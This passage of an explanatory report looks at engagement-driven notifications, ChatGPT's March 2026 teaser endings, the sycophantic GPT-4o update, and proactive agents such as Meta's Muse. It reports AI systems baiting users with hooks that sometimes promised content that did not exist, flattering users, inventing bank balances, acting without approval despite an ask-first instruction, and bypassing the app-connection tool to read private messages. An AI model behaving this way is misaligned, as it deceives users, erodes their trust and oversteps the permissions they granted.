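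Plan A: 0.10 × (1 − 0.995^14) / 0.005 = 1.4 opens

Plan B: 0.10 × (1 − 0.99^70) / 0.01 = 5.1 opens

The same sum gives the later totals.

| Days | Opens per user, Plan A | Opens per user, Plan B | Still unmuted, Plan A | Still unmuted, Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.4 | 5.1 | 93% | 49% |
| 60 | 5.2 | 9.5 | 74% | 5% |
| 139 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 365 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 16% | Almost none |

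Plan B gets more than three times as many opens as Plan A in a two-week test. By then about half of Plan B's users have muted the app, but the test doesn't count the future opens lost as a result. Checking only the latest day's results would also mislead a manager, because Plan B still brings in more opens on day 14. Plan A doesn't pull ahead on daily opens until day 37, and its running total overtakes Plan B's around day 139.

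In this model, Plan B eventually falls behind only because sending more messages a day makes each one more likely to cause a mute. Over a very long period, total opens approach 0.10 / m, which is 20 for Plan A and 10 for Plan B. The number of messages per day doesn't appear in that limit, so if m were the same for both plans, Plan B would also approach 20, and sooner.

The example simplifies by assuming a constant chance of muting. In an article on testing notifications, the programmer Dan McKinley points out that repeated messages to the same person are not independent trials, since the fifth is more likely than the first to make someone uninstall an app. If irritation builds up like this, a two-week test would miss even more of the harm. The example also leaves out people who open the app on their own, who were the source of Facebook's gain.

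### How often short tests mislead

Reversals like Facebook's appear to be unusual. Most participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe thought that short and long tests usually show effects in the same direction. In a Netflix analysis of 200 experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. Participants also thought that published accounts exaggerate how common reversals are, because a reversal makes a better story.

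In one of the milder cases, Pinterest tested a badge, the small number on an app's icon that suggests something is waiting inside. The badge raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Although users may well have grown used to it, the badge was still bringing people back after more than a year, so such prompts don't always backfire.

The reassuring record is incomplete, though. In the worked example, two months would have been too short to identify the right choice. Teams also tend to end tests early when the effects are very large, whether good or bad, and few companies run many long tests. The workshop participants agreed that systematic evidence on how effects change over time is scarce. Effects on retention are especially slow to appear. When a social media company changes how it ranks content, half of the long-term effect on daily use can take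 around a month to appear.

A test can also stop being informative once a team starts aiming at its result. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that finds that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60. The company could raise day-7 engagement by sending a notification every seven days, but this might not raise day-60 engagement, because users would be responding to the notification without the interest that previously brought them back.

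Companies can sometimes get a warning in less than a year. In the worked example, a two-week test that recorded mutes would have shown a mute rate of 51% under Plan B and 7% under Plan A. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app, includes this harm in the reward used to train its notification model. The reward rises when a user becomes active and falls when a user turns notifications off, with an adjustable weight on that penalty.

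In a 14-day test, the number of people who revoked permission for notifications fell by 1.9% compared with the previous system, while active days rose by 0.28%. Zhang and colleagues also tracked a variant that learned its rewards directly from past records. Its benefit spiked early and then almost disappeared, a decline that a very short test would have missed. However, the company still decides how much weight the system gives to mutes, and could set it to zero so that the system ignores them.

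### What carries over to companions

Any app that depends on notifications, including a companion, can lose reach when users mute them. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbot makers may face a similar problem when they use short tests to judge changes to a model or its instructions. Facebook's test is a weaker guide to the likely size, or even the direction, of the long-term effect for chatbots.

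Most Facebook notifications referred to an event, and some events mattered more than others, so Facebook could remove the irrelevant ones. A companion's "thinking of you" message doesn't refer to an event. Its value depends almost entirely on whether the user wants to talk at that moment, so the company has less information to filter by. A companion does have the advantage that a language model can write a new message every day, while Duolingo had to write its reminders in advance. Meta has raised the possibility of using language models this way for Instagram's notifications. New wording should slow habituation to a phrase, but it won't help if users have learned that every message is a request to open the app.

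The recovery may not happen on a companion app either. Facebook users who received fewer notifications still had friends, groups and photographs to return for. A companion has to be worth visiting for its own sake, so if someone was returning mainly because of its messages, their use might fall and stay down. Other users might return more willingly once the character stopped pestering them. Only a long test on a companion app could show which group is larger.

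Attachment could make people slower to mute notifications. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's interviews felt responsible for her companion's loneliness even though she suspected the platform of trying to draw her back. If attachment cut the chance of a mute under Plan B from 1% to 0.2% per message, Plan B's long-run total would rise from 10 opens to 50, above Plan A's 20. The company would see this as a success, though some of those opens would come from people who felt guilty.

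The same attachment could make an unwanted message hurt more. A pointless notification from Facebook is a small nuisance, but a companion's complaint about being neglected can read as an accusation from someone the user cares about. One such message might do as much damage as dozens of dull ones, so a model that assumes every message is equally likely to lead to muting would be a poor one. Muting also has different consequences. People can mute Facebook and keep using it happily, but Julia Naftulin's relationship with her EVA AI companion ended when she turned off its notifications.

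Companion companies may also have less reason to care about the long run. Suppose users in the worked example also leave the app for unrelated reasons, such as boredom or lack of money. If more than about 17% leave for such reasons each month, Plan B produces more opens than Plan A however long the company waits, because too few users remain for Plan A to catch up. An app that loses most of its new users within weeks could therefore send five messages a day, measure the results correctly and still decide to keep sending them. Much of the harm would fall on its most loyal users, who would stay long enough to grow tired of the messages.

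## ChatGPT's teaser endings in March 2026

General assistants can also prompt users to keep talking, though their makers have less to gain from long conversations than companion companies do. In early March 2026, users noticed that ChatGPT was ending complete answers with hooks, such as an offer to reveal a surprising fact or a common mistake if they replied. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, toned down the hooks on 16 March but did not say what had caused them. Outsiders have suggested that OpenAI had trained its models on signs of user approval or engagement, or that someone had changed ChatGPT's standing instructions.

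### From the first complaints to the fix

On 3 March OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, an update to ChatGPT's most-used model. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the company had worked on tone and conversational flow in response to user feedback, and it promised fewer "unnecessary dead ends". OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model for harder questions, on 5 March.

On 7 March, users compared ChatGPT's teaser endings on Reddit. When one asked about wolf cuts, a shaggy haircut from the 1970s, ChatGPT ended its answer by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make" that could ruin the cut. It offered another user a "foolproof method" that fashion photographers use. According to MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait*, some users said that the promised information never arrived or didn't exist. Within two days of the first post, people had shared several guides to making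 ChatGPT stop. OpenAI did not respond to MediaCat UK's request for comment.

PCWorld's *ChatGPT quietly fixed its most annoying habit*, published on 11 March 2026, describes a different experience. Its writer returned to ChatGPT after some months away and was relieved that it no longer ended answers with questions such as "Would you like to know more…?" Both accounts may be right, because ChatGPT could have replaced its closing questions with teasing statements.

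On 16 March OpenAI announced a change to GPT-5.3 Instant that it said "reduces teaser-style phrasing" and gives follow-ups a better tone. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give three examples, including "You'll never believe…". On 5 May OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5.5 Instant and said the new model also asked fewer unnecessary follow-up questions.

### Offers and teasers

Another of OpenAI's three examples, "If you want…", can also begin a helpful sentence, so whether it is a teaser depends on what follows. AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Now Withholds Answers to Bait Users Into Follow-Up Prompts* reports that when a Reddit user asked for a list of cars that met certain requirements, ChatGPT supplied one, then added that there were "three even better cars for your needs", one of them "truly underrated".

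A useful ending to the same answer might have been: "These are the closest matches to your requirements. If you tell me how far you drive each year, I can compare what they would cost to run." The user then knows what the assistant is offering and what information it needs, and can decide whether a cost comparison is worth another message. A user who stops reading there still has the best list the assistant could give.

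The teaser gives the user much less to go on, because it doesn't name the cars or give any reason to think they are better. It also undermines the answer above it. If three better cars exist, they belonged in the original list, and if they don't, the teaser is false. Either way, the user has learned that ChatGPT can present a list as an answer without trying to make it the best one.

This doubt can spread to earlier conversations. Someone who asked last week about a medicine's side effects and got a list of five can't tell whether a sixth was missing. The list may have been complete, but the user was relying on ChatGPT to include whatever matters. A companion's teaser, the fear-of-missing-out hook that kept people chatting longest in the Harvard experiment, causes less of this doubt because few people rely on a character's gossip being complete.

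ChatGPT may not have been withholding anything. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and it can produce the words "three even better cars" before it has chosen any. If the user says yes, it must then come up with three. This would explain why some users who accepted such offers got nothing worthwhile.

Some endings combine an offer with a teaser. In *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions*, TechRadar's senior AI editor describes asking ChatGPT about heart valve replacement and getting a full explanation with pictures. ChatGPT then offered to cover survival rates, the patient's experience and famous people who had undergone the operation, adding "there are quite a few". The editor had been ready to leave but spent half an hour reading about celebrities. The editor considered that time wasted, even though ChatGPT had clearly named each topic and the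 editor was free to ignore the offer.

### Testing the models without ChatGPT's instructions

A company can change how a chatbot behaves by training the model further or by rewriting its system prompt, the instructions that the company places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. Developers who access a model directly can omit the system prompt. A researcher about to join Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did this in March and described the results in a LessWrong post, *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*.

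The researcher first asked several GPT-5 models "How can I rake my yard?", a question that often drew teasers on the ChatGPT website. In 450 runs without a system prompt, none of the answers contained a teaser. The researcher then gave eight models from three companies a random selection of questions from AlpacaEval, a standard test set. Another AI model sorted the 864 responses into those that simply answered or asked for clarification, those that offered extra work and those that used bait.

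| Model | Answers tested | Offered extra work | Used bait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 70.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 57.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 126 | 19.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 18.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 16.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 6.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 6.3% | 0% |

The AI judge originally labelled three of the 864 answers as bait, but the researcher read them and disagreed. Those three would hardly change the result. The boundary between an offer and bait matters more, because an ending like the one about heart valves could have counted as either.

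A count of zero does not rule out a low rate. If a model uses bait in a share p of its answers, the chance of seeing none in n independent answers is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Finding none in the 450 runs of the raking question therefore makes a rate above about 0.7% unlikely for that question, averaged across the models tested. For GPT-5.3 Chat's 126 varied answers, the limit is about 2.4%.

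These limits are low enough to reject the simplest training explanation, that the models had learned to add teasers to ordinary answers whatever their instructions. Something about ChatGPT must have triggered the teasers. The system prompt is an obvious candidate, but ChatGPT can also draw on a user's past conversations and saved preferences, and OpenAI may run a different version of a model there from the one it offers developers.

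The researcher also took the timing as evidence that the teasers came from the models' instructions rather than their training. Teasers seemed to appear in several ChatGPT models at once, and the raking question still produced them on 16 March but not on 17 March. A company can add or delete a sentence in the instructions of several models much faster than it can retrain them all. The start date is less certain than the end date, because the researcher inferred it from posts on Twitter and called this part of the argument speculative. TechRadar's editor linked the teasers to the release of the two new models, which could have brought new training, new instructions or both.

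A quick fix does not prove that the system prompt was the original cause, because new instructions can also suppress a habit that came from training. To settle the matter, someone could run the same model with ChatGPT's prompts from before and after 16 March, then remove the changed sentences one at a time. The LessWrong post includes no run with ChatGPT's own prompt.

### What training could have contributed

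The LessWrong post leaves open the possibility that training made the models prone to writing teasers when given certain instructions. The results above give this some support, since GPT-5.4 mini offered more work in 70.6% of its answers even without a system prompt. If OpenAI had then told ChatGPT to stop closing with questions, or to keep conversations flowing, its habit of offering more work might have turned into promising secrets. This is a guess, but it would explain both the PCWorld writer's relief and the Reddit users' annoyance.

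Rewarding engagement could teach the habit more directly. MediaCat UK suggests that if people in testing asked more follow-up questions after a hook, ChatGPT may have learned to use hooks more often. Training would have to reward ChatGPT when a user sent another message or came back. Rewarding answers that people like might not be enough, because the teaser in the Harvard farewell experiment made people stay longer without raising the enjoyment they expected.

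OpenAI had used users' approval to train earlier models. In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported that signals such as one-click feedback had shaped GPT-4o, the default model in early 2025. According to other passages of the article quoted by the blogger ziyunli, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred. Employees called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on these signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, and some staff warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe.

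This history makes the training explanation plausible but doesn't show that training caused the teasers. The evidence favours the system prompt as the immediate cause, because the models didn't produce teasers by default in the tests.

### The flattering update of April 2025

Eleven months earlier, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that had done well in early user tests. The company rolled it out on 24 and 25 April 2025, and users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising them too much. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

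*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, reconstructs the decision from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had tested several candidate versions on small groups of users, who preferred the answers of one that staff called HH. Four employees said users were also more likely to return to HH daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off and was too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

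In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that this was "the wrong call". The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believed had helped weaken the main reward signal that was keeping flattery in check. None of its formal pre-launch tests measured flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It also acknowledged that ChatGPT's default personality affects how much people trust it.

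The writer Kelsey Piper, quoted by Fortune, compared the episode to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that beat the original in taste tests and then met a public revolt. A short test may not show how people will react to a week of compliments, just as a sip may not show how they will react to a whole can. It also hides how indiscriminate the praise is. A man whose business plan ChatGPT calls brilliant may believe it until he sees screenshots of the same praise for a soggy cereal cafe.

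OpenAI's response to ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 shows why the speed of the March 2026 fix can't identify what caused the teaser endings. OpenAI traced the flattery largely to training, but its first remedy was to change the system prompt, late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring an older model, which took about 24 hours. Outsiders also found a possible cause in the system prompt. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the change. The old prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

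Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, doubted that a new instruction would be enough. He told Goldman that telling a model not to flatter might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". Similarly, a model that stops writing "You'll never believe…" could still leave the best item off a list, which would be harder to notice. The published tests looked for bait, not missing content, so they wouldn't catch this.

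After the rollback, OpenAI promised to consider a model's behaviour before every launch and to block launches over expert doubts, even when user tests looked good. In a 2025 post titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the developer Simon Willison called overruling the experts' doubts about GPT-4o the biggest mistake. If the teasers came from an edited system prompt, they may have bypassed a review designed for new models. OpenAI hasn't published an account of the March episode like the one it gave for GPT-4o, so outsiders don't know whether anyone at the company noticed the teasers before users did.

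### What OpenAI measures

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well." It said it cared more about whether people left having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. By that standard, the half hour of reading about celebrities was a failure. OpenAI also began showing reminders to take a break during long sessions.

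In the same statement, OpenAI said it also paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to. Return visits are a better guide to usefulness than time spent, since someone who gets a quick, correct answer may come back the next day. But the flattering version of GPT-4o had done better on daily returns only four months earlier. A return visit is counted the same whether someone came back because the assistant solved their problem or because it made them feel clever.

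Later reporting suggests that the number of returning users remained a priority. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, replied that the company was building ChatGPT "to help users thrive and reach their goals" and repeated that return visits show that it is useful. The company calls its aim "healthy engagement".

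In a December memo, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over competition from Google and asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", Schechner and colleagues reported. Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on those signals and could now benefit from them. GPT-5.3 Instant came out three months later. Nothing published connects the memo to the teasers, but the memo shows that OpenAI still used user approval as a guide after April.

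In April 2026 OpenAI began introducing advertisements on its Free and Go plans in Australia, New Zealand and Canada. It can now earn advertising revenue when a free user sends an extra message to learn about three underrated cars. MediaCat UK argues that keeping users for longer would make ChatGPT more attractive to advertisers, and notes that 80% of ChatGPT's users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. Advertising gives OpenAI a motive to prolong conversations, but that isn't evidence that it wrote the teasers on purpose. OpenAI also had reason to remove them, since subscribers pay for answers they can rely on.

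### Complaints and lost users

The complaints show that the teasers annoyed some people, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many. The evidence that anyone left is weaker. Some users said online that they had stopped using ChatGPT, according to Particle.news's summary of the complaints. Such posts are a poor measure of how many people left, because people who say they are quitting don't always quit and those who do often don't announce it.

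OpenAI's overall figures can't show how the teasers affected ChatGPT use, because competition, new features and many other changes also affect them. Early in 2026, Altman told employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*. In April, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that too many subscribers were leaving and that ChatGPT had missed its target of one billion weekly users. But the deadline for that target was the end of 2025, before the complaints began, and the Journal didn't attribute the cancellations to the teasers. In June, OpenAI reported in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* that people were using ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time.

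The 2025 GPT-4o episode suggests that complaints are a poor measure of how many users leave. While the model's most vocal critics were mocking its flattery, the approach behind it had produced what one person who worked on the model called a "'wow' bump" in daily users. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, other users complained that they had lost a friend. The critics and the users who kept coming back may have been largely different people.

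Only a long randomised comparison, like Facebook's, could have measured any loss from the teasers, but only nine days passed between the complaints and the fix. The teasers may have driven away almost no users while making many of them a little less sure that an answer was complete. A count of active users would not show that loss of trust, because someone who now checks every list against a second source is still an active user.

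Many of the annoyed users looked for a way to keep using ChatGPT. TechRadar's editor added an instruction in its settings not to suggest related topics or extras unless asked, which greatly reduced the follow-ups but did not end them. The instruction also blocks useful offers, so users who adopt it must think of the next step themselves. Users who never saw the guides, or never realised that the teasers could be turned off, could only reply to them or ignore them.

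## Personal agents that act and interrupt unasked

ChatGPT's teasers came only after the user had asked something, but a proactive agent acts or sends messages without being asked at the time. It might draft a report overnight, warn that a train is late or reorder the dog food. People who sign up for such an agent want some interruptions, so an agent that never interrupts would also fail them.

### A rule for interrupting

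Researchers who study proactive agents still cite *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), in which Eric Horvitz of Microsoft described LookOut, an add-on for the Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the chance that they would want to schedule something in response. It then did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar with the details filled in.

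LookOut chose the option with the highest expected value for the user. In the simplest case, an agent should interrupt only if

p × B > C

where p is the probability that the user wants the help, B is the benefit if they do, and C is the cost of the interruption. Suppose the help would save 10 minutes and the interruption costs 2. The agent should then speak only if p is above 2/10, or 20%. At exactly 20%, four out of five interruptions waste 2 minutes each, and the fifth saves 8 minutes after its own cost, so the user comes out even.

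The threshold depends on what the user is doing. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted interruption does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task. If the interruption wastes 6 minutes instead of 2, the threshold rises to 60%. A user in a hurry may lose more if the agent stays silent, which lowers the threshold.

An agent that is unsure can ask first. Suppose a question wastes half a minute if the user says no, and a user who says yes gains 7 minutes instead of 8 because answering takes time. The agent should then stay silent if p is below about 7%, ask if p is between 7% and 60%, and act without asking if p is above 60%.

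LookOut also timed its offers of help. Horvitz found that people took longer to be ready for help with scheduling when an email was long, so the program waited longer before offering it. Horvitz wanted the program to behave like a "courteous butler". If the user ignored a spoken question, LookOut's animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Users could set the thresholds for when the program asked and when it acted.

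Clippy, the animated paperclip that Microsoft introduced in Office 97, became famous for offering help with letters to people who didn't need it and for coming back after they dismissed it. Microsoft turned it off by default in 2001 and later removed it. Microsoft earned nothing from Clippy through advertising or longer sessions, so a company can annoy users this way without a financial motive, simply by overestimating how often they want help.

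### Counting the company's gain

Horvitz's rule counts only what the user gains and loses. A company can do the same calculation with its own gains and losses, and the answer may be very different. Suppose one message in ten brings the user back to an app, and each visit earns the company 1 cent, so a message earns 0.1 cents on average. Suppose also that one message in 200 makes the user mute the app, which costs the company 10 cents in lost visits, or 0.05 cents per message. The company then makes an average profit of 0.05 cents on each message. Its calculation leaves out the 10 minutes the user might save and the 2 minutes the interruption takes, and the chance that the user wants help matters only if it affects visits or mutes.

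A company that weighed the user's interests along with its own would still interrupt more often than Horvitz's rule allows. If it valued each interruption as much as 1.5 minutes of the user's time, the threshold in the first example would fall from 20% to 5%, and at 2 minutes it would fall to zero.

Users can't see which calculation a company has made, so they have to judge from the messages alone whether the agent is working for them.

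### Correct work, less trust

An agent can lose trust even when its work is correct. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) uses "intervention depth" for how far an agent goes without the user's approval. The agent can prepare material in the background, suggest an action and wait, or carry the action out.

They asked 30 students and working professionals, most of whom had used AI agents, to read four logs of a simulated week and imagine being the user. In one example, the user takes a language class and tells the agent to ask before adding any review session to the calendar. On day 2 the agent asks, and the user agrees. On day 3 the user repeats the instruction. On day 4, without asking, the agent adds a 15-minute session that doesn't clash with anything, then tells the user.

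Participants rated their trust in the agent from 1 to 5 after days 2, 4 and 7. The agent's work was correct throughout, and only its intervention depth varied.

| Agent's previous step | Agent's next step | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| As the user wanted | As the user wanted | +0.17 |
| As the user wanted | Too much or too little initiative | −1.86 |
| Too much or too little initiative | Too much or too little initiative | −0.44 |
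| Too much or too little initiative | As the user wanted | +1.27 |

A lapse reduced trust by more than a return to good behaviour restored. When the agent behaved well, lapsed and then behaved well again, average trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the final step 4.71 out of 5 for appropriateness. One explained that "there is no guarantee it will not repeat the earlier behavior".

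Too little initiative damaged trust as well. One participant stopped trusting an agent that kept asking for approval after the user had told it not to. But people minded unnecessary questions less than unauthorised actions. When the user wanted to approve each step, participants chose an agent that asked but left something out over one that did complete work without asking in 68.3% of comparisons. When the user had delegated the task, they chose an agent that left something out but didn't ask over one that did complete work but asked needlessly in only 15.0% of comparisons.

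Participants imagined somebody else's calendar, and the questionnaire reminded them of their earlier ratings, which may have encouraged them to report a change. The simulated week also allowed only one good step after a lapse. Trust might recover fully after a month of good behaviour, or a real user might have disconnected the agent by then.

The study also suggests that people will accept a lot of unrequested work if it doesn't interrupt them. In only 26.7% of cases would participants accept correct help that competed with their current task. In 97.8% of cases, they would accept work the agent did while they slept, even if it needed correcting in the morning. When immediate help would take ten minutes to review and threatened no deadline, 64.4% still preferred to have it later. Some of the others wanted to be there to correct the agent if it went in the wrong direction.

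Current agents handle these distinctions poorly. Oh and colleagues tested nine AI models in simulated scenarios lasting seven to ten days. The best, Claude Opus 5, matched the user's preferred depth only 52.4% of the time. Across all nine, the models made no valid attempt at 77% of the tasks users had told them to carry out. Newer models may do better, and the main tests ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off.

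The researchers also had AI models rate how much a user would trust each agent. These ratings correlated strongly with the quality of the agent's work (0.70) but weakly with whether the agent had respected the user's preferred depth (0.23). A company that relied on such ratings to test an agent could easily miss the behaviour that reduced trust most in the human study.

### Proactive help at work

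Trials with people doing their own jobs give a better idea of when interruptions are welcome. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) added a proactive feature to a JetBrains programming tool and followed 15 professional developers through five days of ordinary work. The feature offered to improve the code when a developer gave the AI an unclear instruction, rejected an edit it had proposed, or committed changes (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history).

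The developers took up 52% of the offers that followed a commit and 46% of those that followed an unclear instruction. After a rejected edit they took up only 31% and actively dismissed 62%. One said these offers felt "like advertisement". It seems that developers who rejected an edit usually knew what they wanted and were busy doing it, whereas the designers had thought they might still need help. Horvitz's rule would explain the difference, since these developers were less likely to want help and the interruption probably disrupted them more.

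Take-up of the offers made after commits stayed steady over the five days, with no sign of habituation. But the number of machines in active use fell from 18 to 8, and the steady rate may partly reflect who was left, because developers who disliked the offers had more reason to stop. Kuo and colleagues note that 8 of the 18 kept using the feature after the required period, and they take this as a sign that its value went beyond novelty. Without a comparison group, the trial can't show whether the interruptions drove anyone away.

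Many of the developers found the feature useful without fully trusting it. Only 27% rated its suggestions as reliable, but 66% said they finished tasks more quickly. They responded to unrequested suggestions in 45 seconds on average, compared with 101 seconds for suggestions they had asked for. This could be because the agent's timing was good, or because the developers asked harder questions than those the agent addressed unprompted.

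An earlier study of proactive programming help, *Assistance or Disruption* (2025), recorded 398 unprompted interventions. Users engaged with 53.3% of them and ignored or failed to notice 34.7%, while 12.1% were disruptive. Interventions between tasks again worked best.

A longer trial found no sign that people tired of proactive help. *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026) followed volunteers at a university over several months. On average, those with a proactive assistant rated its helpfulness at 4.3 out of 5 and their frustration at 2.4, compared with 3.9 and 2.9 in the control group. Both groups rated their own productivity at 3.8. The control group's frustration later fell to about the same level as the proactive group's. Participants dropped out every month, so the later surveys may again have missed the people who liked the assistant least.

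Good timing may also make an agent seem more well-meaning. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), participants rated a system that offered help at suitable moments as more efficient, dependable and benevolent than versions that offered it at unsuitable or random ones. Competence and goodwill are separate parts of trust in theory, but a badly timed offer may lead a user to rate the agent lower on both.

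An agent in a shared workspace has to satisfy several people at once. An interruption that saves one colleague ten minutes may take two minutes from each of five others. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) studied a proactive agent that a company placed in its employees' workflows and shared digital spaces, and found diverse and often polarised views.

### Muse and Dots

Meta and OpenAI launched personal agents for consumers in September 2026. Meta released Muse on 8 September for people aged 18 and over. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) describes how Meta promoted it. Such agents can answer emails, book appointments and buy things online without direct instructions. Muse also sends messages between conversations. Pearl's *Meta's Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors* (2026) reports that Muse soon topped the US download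 chart for iPhone apps and that Meta began testing a feature that makes phone calls for users.

Users control Muse mainly through permissions. They choose which apps to connect, and Meta says each person's agent runs on its own isolated virtual computer. These controls limit what Muse can see and do, but not necessarily how often it writes to them, which users might want to choose separately.

OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, using accounts the user has connected. OpenAI first offered them on its more expensive plans, then opened them on 2 December to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). The user's choice of accounts limits what a Dot can do, but a Dot with access to the user's email can still write to their employer. OpenAI does not appear to have published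 how many people use Dots.

Muse had passed 10 million downloads by mid-November, and about a quarter of the people who had set up accounts were using it each day, according to the Reuters investigation *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026). That is a high share for a new app, though Meta had promoted Muse heavily to the 3.6 billion users of its other services. No account was more than about ten weeks old, so the daily-use figure is weak evidence of how many people will stay.

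### The messages that unnerved Meta's staff

Unrequested messages from Muse alarmed some Meta employees. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted behaviour by Muse. One employee regularly used it to check the weather and tides for fishing. In early November it added, "BTW, two bank updates", and gave balances for a Capital One and a Charles Schwab account. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared it was sending him someone else's information. Other employees received messages about childcare and career advice they had not asked for, and about orders they had not placed.

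Muse reminded another employee to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She called it "an extreme privacy violation" and said she had not given Muse access to other apps. A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones.

Meta described the examples as isolated incidents. Its spokesperson said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, or information the model had made up, and that the company had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real. In the Fortune article *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*, Ma (2026) treats the messages as confirmed hallucinations but doesn't say who confirmed them.

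Meta also disputed the claim about default access, saying that Android users must opt in before any app can read their notifications and that Mac users must confirm their choice twice. Both accounts could be partly true, since a person can tap "allow" during set-up without realising what it covers. Reuters tested this with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit. When testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on an Android phone and an Apple laptop, it bypassed Meta's tool for connecting apps and used permissions from the initial set-up. Meta added that its employees use different versions of Muse from the public and test them to find such problems.

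Most of these complaints are about privacy, not interruption. The bank balances arrived inside a chat the employee wanted to have, so reading them took him a few seconds. A reminder to answer one's sister might easily pass Horvitz's test, and the employee who received it objected to how Muse knew about the message. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*, says that staff also raised privacy concerns over reports that human contractors had placed some of Muse's phone calls. The unrequested career advice comes closer to a complaint about interruption, but none of the employees quoted said that Muse wrote too often.

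These problems need different remedies. Sending fewer messages would not reassure someone who believes that Muse is reading her private conversations. It might hide the problem, since she learned of the access only from the reminder. Stricter permissions would not stop an agent from sending useless messages based on information it is allowed to use.

The two problems may be connected. According to Fortune, a member of Meta's Superintelligence team wrote that Muse appeared to be hallucinating because of built-in prompts designed to engage users between sessions. If so, some of the messages were failed attempts to engage users. A model instructed to start a conversation may invent news when it has none to report. The team member said the inventions tended towards "the most uncomfortable topics", such as finances and security, which few people can ignore.

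Horvitz's agent could always choose to do nothing, but an agent that has to find something to say each day cannot. Better fact-checking would fix only part of this problem, because the agent would make a true but pointless remark instead of inventing a bank balance.

The hallucination explanation may reassure people about privacy, but it does little to make them trust Muse's competence. Someone who has received an invented balance has reason to doubt the next real one, and the next warning about a missed payment. Meanwhile, Montana's attorney general is leading a multistate investigation into reports that Muse profiled users and exposed data such as bank balances, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026).

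### How useful agents lose attention

Users can tire of a task agent even if every message it sends passes Horvitz's test. At the 20% threshold, up to four in five messages may be unwanted, and the rule counts each one as a separate loss of 2 minutes. The rule doesn't include the chance that one of them will lead the user to mute the agent, as people do with other apps that send too many notifications.

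The rule can include this cost. Let m be the chance that an unwanted message leads to a mute, and L the value of the future help the user would then miss. The agent should speak only if

p > (C + mL) / (B + mL)

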